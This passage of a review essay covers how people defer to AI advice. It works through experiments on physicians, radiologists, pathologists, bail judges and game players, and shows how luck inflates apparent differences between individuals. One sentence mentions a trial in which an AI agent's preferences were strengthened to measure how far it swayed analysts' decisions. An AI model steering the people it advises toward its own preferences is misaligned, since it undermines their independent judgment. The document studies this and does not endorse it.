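Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the tool was so unreliable. Deferring to it did turn out badly, but the participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI. Someone who can't remember the color of a uniform, and who has found chatbots useful for facts before, can reasonably accept the AI's answer. It is harder to excuse the people who abandoned a right answer, but they too may have thought the AI was more likely to be right than their memory of a film.

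Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave people evidence that an AI was wrong. They recruited people online who said they were physicians. In the first experiment, 105 of them each treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label.

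On average, the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favorable label and 56% of the others. About ten more patients therefore went untreated in the second group of 30. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the patients with the favorable label and 51 for the others, though the correct answer was 50 for both groups.

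In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favorable label and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for these groups, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. Treatment decisions clearly followed the labels, but the claim about learning seems weaker. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, observed recovery rates would often differ by about 14 points (the standard error of the difference) by chance, even if the true rates were identical. The physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points, so the outcomes each physician saw were only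 weak evidence against what they believed.

In the second experiment, the rating of 67.6 is close to 70%, the recovery rate among treated patients, perhaps because many physicians overlooked how many people recover without the drug. People can make that mistake without an AI. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human. The same team had found the same pattern in two earlier experiments with members of the public, where the labels were not presented as an AI's, so the label itself may matter more than its source.

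Giving people both right and wrong advice can show whether they tell the two apart. Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, a report on work by Shaw and Nave, describes an experiment in which 359 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Those rates include only questions where people chose to use the chatbot, presumably because they wanted help. Part of the 13-point difference must also be coincidence, since people answering alone would give the right answer more often than the particular wrong answer the chatbot offered.

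### Why these are not everyday rates

The experiments above measure how people respond to an AI that researchers set up to be wrong or to take sides. We can learn little from them about how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use unless we also know how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose people had followed the AI on the film questions just as readily, at 67%, but it had been right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would have been about 0.33 × 27.5% + 0.67 × 90%, or 69%, two and a half times what they managed alone. The same deference that lost them two-thirds of their right answers would have greatly improved their results. An accuracy of 90% is plausible for other questions and other models. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy,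 but were often right on the others.

The follow rate would probably change too, though it isn't obvious in which direction. People might stop consulting an AI that was often wrong, and they would be more careful if a patient's health or their own job depended on the answer. But someone who has seen a model be right for months may have stopped checking by the time it makes a serious mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. In Anthropic's trial, the researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, so an agent in everyday use may well have less influence.

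Researchers still have good reason to control the advice. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person would have to judge about 200 ordinary cases to encounter 20 mistakes, and few volunteers would do that many. Assigning the advice at random also shows how it affects people's decisions, which ordinary records can't do.

Experiments with less artificial advice give a different impression. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence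 interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The algebra of the follow rate explains the second result. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often ends up with an accuracy between their own and the model's, so they can never beat the better of the two.

Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from an earlier set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. A follow rate of 0.78 would produce that score, and people would have done better by always following the AI. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. No single follow rate can produce 90% from 81% and 73%, so these participants must have been choosing which advice to take.

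The same pattern holds across the whole collection. People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

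The meta-analysis doesn't support a general claim that people defer too much, because in the experiments where the AI was better, the average participant would have scored higher by deferring completely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular office. The experiments ended in 2023, so nearly all of them involved much weaker AI than people use now.

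The newer paper *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn how reliable the AI was. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in experiments that told participants whether their answers were right. In experiments that explained the AI's advice, combinations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and worse when they didn't. But these comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways that explain the results.

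Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people alongside a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions. It was wrong while people were right on only 8.9%, so people could add little. For the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. People seem to have adopted the model's good suggestions without getting much better at catching its bad ones.

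### How much of the difference between two people is luck

An average follow rate of 0.72 could come from 50 people who each follow the model on about 72% of disagreements, or from 36 who always follow it and 14 who never do. These are very different situations for a bank deciding how to organize its analysts. To tell them apart, the bank has to measure individuals, which is much harder than measuring a group.

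Suppose the bank shows an analyst ten applications on which the model's advice is wrong, and that in the long run she would get 35% of such cases right. This is what we would expect of someone who is right 70% of the time alone and follows the model half the time. On ten cases she won't score exactly 35%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

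√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 10) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

If 100 analysts each had a true accuracy of 35%, then after ten cases about nine of them would have at most one right answer, and nine or ten would have six or more. A manager would be tempted to send the first group for training and put the second in charge of difficult cases, though both groups have the same true accuracy.

The estimated follow rate is even less precise, because it comes from subtracting one uncertain number from another. If the analyst also sees ten cases on which the model is right, her estimated follow rate has a standard error of about 19 points, so a true rate of 0.5 could easily come out as 0.3 or 0.7. Cutting the standard error to 5 points would take about 142 cases on which the model is right and 142 on which it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the bank would need roughly 710 ordinary applications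 per analyst to find 142 on which the model was wrong.

Most experiments record far fewer decisions per person than this. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how physicians respond to advice when reading X-rays, noted that physicians varied in their decisions, but it used only eight cases so that enough of them would finish. Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions, and Anthropic's trial had four decisions per analyst. If all 50 analysts in that trial had had the same 86% chance of siding with the agent each time, about 27 would have sided with it on all four decisions, 18 on three and 5 on two or fewer. A reader could easily mistake this chance variation for a difference between compliant and stubborn people.

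The simplest way to remove the effect of luck is to subtract its variance (the square of the standard deviation) from the variance observed across people. This works when luck is unrelated to a person's true rate, because the observed variance is then the sum of the real variance and the variance due to luck. If measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across the analysts and luck alone accounts for 15, the real standard deviation is √(20² − 15²), or about 13 points, so the analysts differ by much less than their scores suggest.

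The bank can check this directly by measuring every analyst again on ten different applications. Real ability will carry over to the second set, but luck won't. With the figures above, the correlation between scores on the two sets should be about 0.44. If it came out near zero, there would be no sign of lasting differences between the analysts.

A hierarchical model does something similar with a single set of data. It assumes that each person's true rate comes from a common distribution, and estimates the center and spread of that distribution together with the individual rates. It then pulls each person's score towards the group average, and pulls harder when the score rests on fewer cases:

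estimate = group average + w × (own score − group average),

where w is the real variance divided by the observed variance. In the example, w is 175/400, or 0.44. An analyst who scored 65% in a group averaging 35% would get an estimate of 35 + 0.44 × 30, or about 48%. Had she seen 40 cases instead of ten, the estimate would be about 58%. When researchers estimate the distribution from the same data and then use it to adjust the scores, they call the method empirical Bayes. It makes estimates more accurate on average, but at a price: an analyst who really is exceptional will look more ordinary than she is until she has built up a longer record.

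### How far people really differ

Vinas and colleagues had each physician see 30 patients with each label, which is enough for a rough test of individual differences, though that wasn't the study's aim. We can measure how much a physician depended on the labels by subtracting the share of "barely sensitive" patients they treated from the share of "highly sensitive" patients they treated. In the first experiment this difference averaged 34 points, and the reported effect size implies a standard deviation across physicians of about 37 points. If all the physicians had been identical, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 11 points.

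Squaring these figures shows that luck accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. The same is true of the second experiment, where the average difference was 42 points and the standard deviation about 44. So the physicians really did differ a lot. A standard deviation larger than the average implies that some physicians made little or no distinction between the labels, while others treated nearly everyone with one label and few with the other. Those who made little or no distinction were not necessarily all skeptical of the AI. In the first experiment, treating every patient was the right decision, and a physician who did so would also have shown no difference.

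These patients were imaginary, and the only information about them was a label. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading real chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fractured rib, on a scale from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the ground truth, and how much closer it came when the radiologist could see an AI's probabilities.

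The average improvement with the AI was less than 0.1 points, but individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, and the middle half spanned 0.8 points. Without the AI, their average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, and the middle half spanned 2.0 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the AI's effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

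To adjust for luck, Yu and colleagues used empirical Bayes to pull each radiologist's result towards the average, then split the radiologists into two halves by how much they had benefited. The better half improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36. The paper reports an extremely small p-value for this difference, but that means little because dividing people by their results guarantees that the halves will differ. The size of the difference is more informative. If luck had been the only source of variation, the adjustment should have removed nearly all of it, but 0.83 points remained.

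Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from the AI when they measured the two on different sets of cases. When both were measured on the same cases, the radiologists who made the largest errors without the AI seemed to gain the most from it, with each extra point of error accompanied by about 0.36 points more improvement. Luck can produce this pattern, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without the AI will usually do better on the same X-rays next time, with or without help. Similarly, if a bank gave its fraud model only to the analysts who had just done worst on a test, they would probably improve, and the bank might wrongly credit the model.

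Two people who defer equally to an AI can gain different amounts of accuracy if their skill differs, so a change in accuracy doesn't directly measure dependence. The spread that Yu and colleagues found therefore mixes differences in deference with differences in skill and in the ability to recognize when the AI is wrong. That ability was limited. When the AI's probability was more than 80 points from the truth, its advice increased the radiologists' errors by an average of 16.8 points. There were only 371 such readings, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was within 20 points of the truth and its advice reduced errors by an average of 0.7 points.

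The readings belong to a larger collection, Collab-CXR, published in *Scientific Data* in 2025. It covers 227 radiologists and the same 324 patient cases, read with and without the AI and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same cases under every condition, so other researchers can compare how one person read identical X-rays in each. An earlier analysis of the experiments, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. The farm analysts and film fans behaved very differently, which suggests that trained people doing their usual work may defer much less than people doing an unfamiliar task.

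Judges show a different kind of variation, in the quality of their overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail decisions in which a judge could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Selective labeling makes override quality hard to measure for detained defendants, as it does for declined bank applicants. The study developed statistical methods to get around this and estimated how each judge's overrides compared with what the algorithm would have achieved.

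About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these chose their overrides no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that looked only at the average would conclude that it should stop judges from overriding the algorithm, and would lose the better decisions made by that 10%.

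## Why do some people defer more than others?

The physicians and radiologists in these experiments differed in how much they deferred to a model by more than chance can explain. Employers would like to know in advance who will defer more, and the usual answer is novices. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount even superior recommendations and novices tend to follow even poor ones, mainly because of how competent each person feels. If this is right, a bank could use an analyst's years of service to guess how often she will follow a model's advice.

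### Deferring more and having more to gain

Much of the evidence for the usual answer confuses how often people defer with how much they stand to gain or lose by deferring. The change in accuracy, r(q − a), depends on both the rate of deference, r, and the gain or loss from deferring, q − a. Suppose a fraud model is right 80% of the time, and a novice and an expert both follow it in half of the cases where they disagree with it. They defer equally often, but their accuracy can change by different amounts.

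| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 90% |
| With the model, where it is right | 80% | 95% |
| With the model, where it is wrong | 30% | 45% |
| With the model, overall | 70% | 85% |

The novice and the expert defer equally, but the novice's accuracy rises by 10 points overall and the expert's falls by 5. On the cases where the model is wrong, the expert looks more dependent, because her accuracy drops by 45 points and the novice's by only 30. Her drop is larger because she would have answered more of those cases correctly without the model.

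*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compared radiology readers by experience in 13 studies. In several, the less experienced readers gained more from AI, although many of the studies had only one reader in a subgroup. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a 2013 analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an older kind of computer aid. On 45 fairly easy cases, the aid raised the cancer detection rate of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points. On 15 difficult cases, it lowered the rate of the six best readers by 14.5 points. The best readers could have lost that much without deferring any more than their colleagues.

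Most research on expertise reports only the change in performance. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Of these, 33 measured how well clinicians performed with an AI, and only 18 measured what they did with its advice.

### Skill

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, ran an experiment that can be used to estimate how often people of different skill follow an AI's recommendations. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Each player judged 20 practice videos, then 40 alone, then 40 with an AI assistant's recommendations and feedback on the right answer, then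 40 with recommendations but no feedback. The researchers simulated the assistant so that it was right on exactly 75% of the videos.

They then sorted the players into three groups by score in the round without the assistant. The last two rows below are rough estimates from the published averages. The estimates use each group's accuracy without the assistant as its baseline and assume that the assistant's mistakes fell on videos of ordinary difficulty.

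| | Low performers (16) | Middle performers (33) | High performers (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the assistant | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Agreement with the assistant | 74% | 67% | 73% |
| Right where the assistant was right | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Right where the assistant was wrong | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Estimated follow rate on right advice | 54% | 29% | 22% |
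| Estimated follow rate on wrong advice | 29% | 12% | 9% |

In this experiment, the novices did defer more, whether the advice was good or bad. The agreement rate doesn't show this, because the high performers' agreement with the assistant came mostly from both being right. The estimates for the high performers are very imprecise, since there were only nine of them and they had few mistakes to correct.

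People who defer more than others do not necessarily defer too much. The low performers deferred the most of the three groups, but still not enough. Their own answers were hardly better than chance, and they would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. The high performers would have lost 13 points by accepting everything, and they avoided this by mostly keeping their own answers.

Inkpen and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.59 between a player's accuracy when working alone and their improvement with the assistant. Luck must explain some of this, as it did with the radiologists, because both figures use the player's score on the same 40 videos. But it probably explains only a small part of the low performers' 16-point gain. They had also scored lower in the practice round, which the researchers didn't use to form the groups, with 53% against the high performers' 83%.

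Luck seems to matter more among the middle performers, of whom 20 improved, two stayed the same and 11 got worse. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that the assistant had a mixed effect on people about as accurate as it was. But a score on 40 videos is noisy, and if all 33 players had truly gained six points, about eight would still have scored lower in the last round.

### Where a person's weaknesses lie

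Two people with the same overall accuracy can be weak on different cases, and this may affect how they respond to the same model. Inkpen and colleagues tested this by giving players one of three versions of the assistant, each correct 75% of the time. The balanced version recognized 75% of stalls and 75% of flowing vessels. The second recognized 95% of flowing vessels but only 55% of stalls, and the third had these rates reversed.

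Working alone, players recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls. The third version was good at detecting stalls, where players were weak, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms on flowing vessels, which players judged well. Players rejected 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 48% of those from the version that tended to miss stalls.

Middle performers gained most from this match. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the stall-catching version, from 66% to 70% with the balanced version, and from 68% to 72% with the version that missed stalls. Six of the eight who used the stall-catching version finished above 75%, the assistant's own accuracy, compared with seven of the 25 who used the other versions. However, eight people is a small group, and across all skill levels the three versions did not differ significantly.

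The players didn't need to understand the assistant to benefit. About 62% thought it made as many mistakes on stalled vessels as on flowing ones, whichever version they had. They presumably rejected its false alarms because they could see that the blood was flowing. A bank analyst who knows a lot about forged documents but little about suspicious spending might likewise override a model's mistakes about documents and accept its mistakes about spending.

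### Experience

The theory of technology dominance holds that experience reduces deference, because people who are new to a task lack the knowledge to check a system's advice and so rely on it. Employers can see a person's years of experience more easily than their skill.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. Eleven of the readers were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced, with an average of more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. For each mammogram, readers saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which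 built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

Inexperienced mammogram readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers were right 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest, subtracting the second figure from the first gives the rate at which each group followed the AI, about 60%, 57% and 37%.

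The same figures imply that the three groups would have been right about 49%, 57% and 72% of the time on their own, though the experiment did not measure this. The very experienced readers' accuracy therefore fell the least when suggestions were wrong, even though it had the furthest to fall, which is good evidence that they deferred less. The other two groups' accuracy on wrong suggestions differed so little that the difference could be chance. When the suggested category was too high, however, inexperienced readers were more biased towards it than moderately experienced readers, and very experienced readers were the least biased.

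Experience reduced deference but did not eliminate it, and the effects may differ in size in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the readers were responding to simulated advice. They would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, separated the effect of experience from that of unaided accuracy more cleanly, though with only three readers at each level of experience. The readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a spot that the software wrongly marked as an aneurysm, so each group made 30 judgments of these spots. Without the software,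 the groups did about equally well, with the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers confidently dismissing the spots 19, 18 and 19 times. With it, they did so 7, 14 and 19 times.

The groups started at the same level, so a difference in starting point can't explain the gap. Deferring to the software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. A hospital that trained them to be more skeptical might lose some of that gain.

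### Experienced pathologists

Differences in experience might still matter among people who are all qualified. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second time limit.

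The AI made people's estimates more accurate on average. But on 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%, someone moved from the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing, to the wrong side with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues call this 7% the rate of automation bias. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the person was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among the cases where over-reliance could happen. On another 29 estimates, people moved from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI.

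The study also measured anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate. Rosbach and colleagues modeled people's second estimates as a weighted mix of their first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's real pull is probably weaker than 0.44, because people's answers would have changed somewhat the second time even if they had ignored the AI. Their new answers and the AI's would both tend towards the truth, so the analysis would attribute some of that change to the AI. The study had no group that did the task twice without the AI for comparison.

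Among 28 pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. On a measure much like the weight of advice, reliance fell by 0.06 with each of three steps up in experience, a difference of 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. Only two had under five years. Experienced pathologists may also repeat their own estimates more consistently, which would show up as lower reliance on this measure.

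### How well experience predicts

Larger studies of clinicians support the usual answer less clearly. In a review, Jackson and colleagues found 17 studies that compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts. Nine found similar improvements, six found larger ones for non-experts and two found larger ones for experts. Eleven studies examined whether clinicians followed the advice. Experts followed it less often in four of them, and the other seven found no clear relationship with expertise. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 decision makers, including the three reader studies above.

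The seven studies that found no clear relationship may have missed one, because the most common measure of clinicians' behavior in the review was agreement with the AI. That measure can hide the fact that skilled people follow the AI less often, as it did in the Stall Catchers experiment.

Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicted how much the AI would help 136 of their radiologists. They looked at years in practice, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, and none of these predicted the benefit. When they combined all three to split the radiologists into two groups, those expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points and those expected to gain more improved by 0.07. Splitting the radiologists according to their actual results had given a gap of 0.83.

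This is strong evidence that a hospital can't use a radiologist's experience to decide who should get AI, but weaker evidence about who defers. The AI barely changed the radiologists' average performance, so experienced radiologists could have deferred less than their juniors without a difference showing up in the results.

Novices seem to defer more on average, especially to wrong advice. But the tendency varies too much between people to be a good guide to any one person. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals should test how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it.

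### Believing that the model is better

How much people defer may depend on how good they think they are compared with the model, whether or not they are right. Inkpen and colleagues asked players to rate the assistant's performance and their own from 1 to 5 after the last round. Of the 30 players who had improved and answered the question, 16 rated the assistant higher than themselves, 11 rated it equal and three rated it lower. Of the 11 who had got worse, one rated it higher, five equal and five lower.

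Performance improved for 16 of the 17 players who thought the assistant was better, and for three of the eight who thought it was worse. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that the first group trusted it more and so followed it more often. Consistent with this, six players, all middle performers, reported ignoring the assistant, and four of them got worse.

The ratings can't show that belief caused the difference, because skill could explain both. Low performers had good reason to rate the assistant above themselves, and they also had the most to gain. Players also gave these ratings after the round, when some may have sensed how well it had gone. Researchers could test this better by telling people at random that they were more or less accurate than the model, then measuring how often they switched to its answer.

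### Confidence

A person seems to defer less on decisions where she is more confident in her own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved reasoning puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The odds of adopting it fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence.

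This was an unplanned analysis, and it compared answers rather than people. A person who is equally sure of everything could have the same follow rate as someone whose confidence varies from puzzle to puzzle. Rosbach and colleagues studied confidence, adjusting for general differences between people. Pathologists who were more confident in an estimate made without the AI relied on it slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in the estimate they made with the AI had relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. That reliance may have raised their confidence, rather than the reverse, because seeing the AI agree with an answer can make anyone more sure of it.

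Most of the evidence on clinicians suggests that less confident ones defer more to AI. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which less confident participants were more likely to switch to an AI's recommendation, and one in which more confident participants were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Following a model when unsure is a sensible rule, and it was the most common strategy among Inkpen and colleagues' players, 19 of whom described it. How well it worked depended on the assistant. Four middle performers used it with the version that caught the stalls people tended to miss, and all four ended up more accurate than the assistant. Five used it with the balanced version, and four of them got worse. The numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that the rule helps most when the model is reliable on the cases that make people hesitate. The rule also fails people, such as novices, who feel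 sure of a wrong answer, because they will not look for help.

### Familiarity with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) argues that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. People who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little are overconfident in it because they haven't learned its limits, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. In a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. As predicted, the least experienced were slightly averse to the algorithm, while people with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

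In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. The authors attribute this to military education and exposure to AI, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets took part in May 2025, at least about two years after the public, and AI had changed a great deal in between. Military academies also select their students, so the cadets may have been more careful before anyone trained them.

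In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to follow an AI assistant, although they trusted its competence less. The study had 407 people decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. The assistant then argued against the experts, and most people who had approved the budget changed their minds. The decision had no correct answer, so the study shows greater reliance among people with higher self-rated AI literacy but doesn't establish over-reliance.

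In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), by contrast, people who were more aware of AI's limitations and ethical problems relied on it slightly less. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) similarly found that clinicians who knew more about machine learning followed a model's recommendations less often, but this finding is based on agreement rates.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "familiarity", which can mean using AI every day, knowing where it fails or believing oneself good with it. These could affect reliance in opposite ways. Frequent use may encourage reliance, but only weakly. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a study of 184 people, found a correlation of 0.16 between how often people used generative AI and how far they relied on its advice, so frequency of use accounted for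 less than 3% of the variation in reliance. An employer who wants analysts to be more careful would probably do better to teach them where its model goes wrong than to give them more practice with AI.

### Personality

Psychologists have proposed that personality, particularly neuroticism (the tendency to worry and react strongly to uncertainty), affects deference. An anxious person might accept a model's answer for reassurance, or might watch for errors and reject advice that looks doubtful. Both seem plausible, so researchers could explain almost any result after the fact.

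*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how easily such results can mislead. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI that was right on 70% of them and once without, 28 days apart. They also completed a questionnaire on five personality traits. The researchers scored the students' X-ray answers against the labels in the public database the X-rays came from, then against the judgment of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

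When students' answers were scored against the database labels, more extraverted students were less accurate, and the result held after correction for testing six traits and abilities at once. When the same answers were scored against the panel's labels, the association disappeared and the estimate pointed the other way. Neuroticism went with slightly lower accuracy under the database labels and higher accuracy under the panel's, though neither result was significant after the correction.

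The panel had judged 23 of the 50 X-rays too ambiguous to call, and the main analysis left them out. The panel was also not clearly the better guide, because when its members graded the X-rays separately, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

One link between personality and reliance did hold up. More neurotic students agreed less often with the AI's wrong answers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But these students were also more accurate without the AI, and a more accurate person agrees with fewer wrong answers even with the same follow rate as everyone else. Baltay and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about personality. A convincing study would need many more people, and its researchers would have to name the trait and predict the direction of its effect beforehand.

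### Attitudes to automation

People's general attitudes toward AI may affect how much they defer to it, because those who expect a machine to be right have less reason to check it. Jackson and colleagues' review covered 11 studies of clinicians' prior attitudes. Clinicians with negative views of AI were less likely to accept its recommendations, and only one study found that attitudes made no difference to decisions.

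Trust may also affect how much people use the evidence behind an AI's answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who scored higher on the trust questionnaire used that evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). They may have relied less on the evidence because they trusted the AI, or trusted the AI because they hadn't seen evidence that would have changed their minds.

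*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* found that people who thought generative AI more capable asked for its advice more often. But once they had the advice, neither their general beliefs about AI nor their age, gender, education or line of work had much to do with how far they relied on it. An analyst whose screen shows a fraud score on every application never has to ask for it, so skepticism may protect her less than it would protect someone who can choose whether to consult a chatbot.

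## What makes the same person defer more or less?

An employer can't quickly change an analyst's skill or confidence, but it can change when she sees the model's advice, what comes with it and what she gains by checking it. Most such changes aim to reduce over-reliance, which is easy on its own because an analyst who never looked at the model would never over-rely on it. It is harder to get her to follow wrong advice less often while still following right advice as often as before.

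### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before acting on a first impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people defer less to an AI when they don't see its suggestion straight away. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swapped it for something similar with less. A simulated AI suggested a swap, and identified the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the meals. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others waited 30 seconds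 for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and some had no AI. Each person worked under two randomly chosen conditions.

The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
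|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

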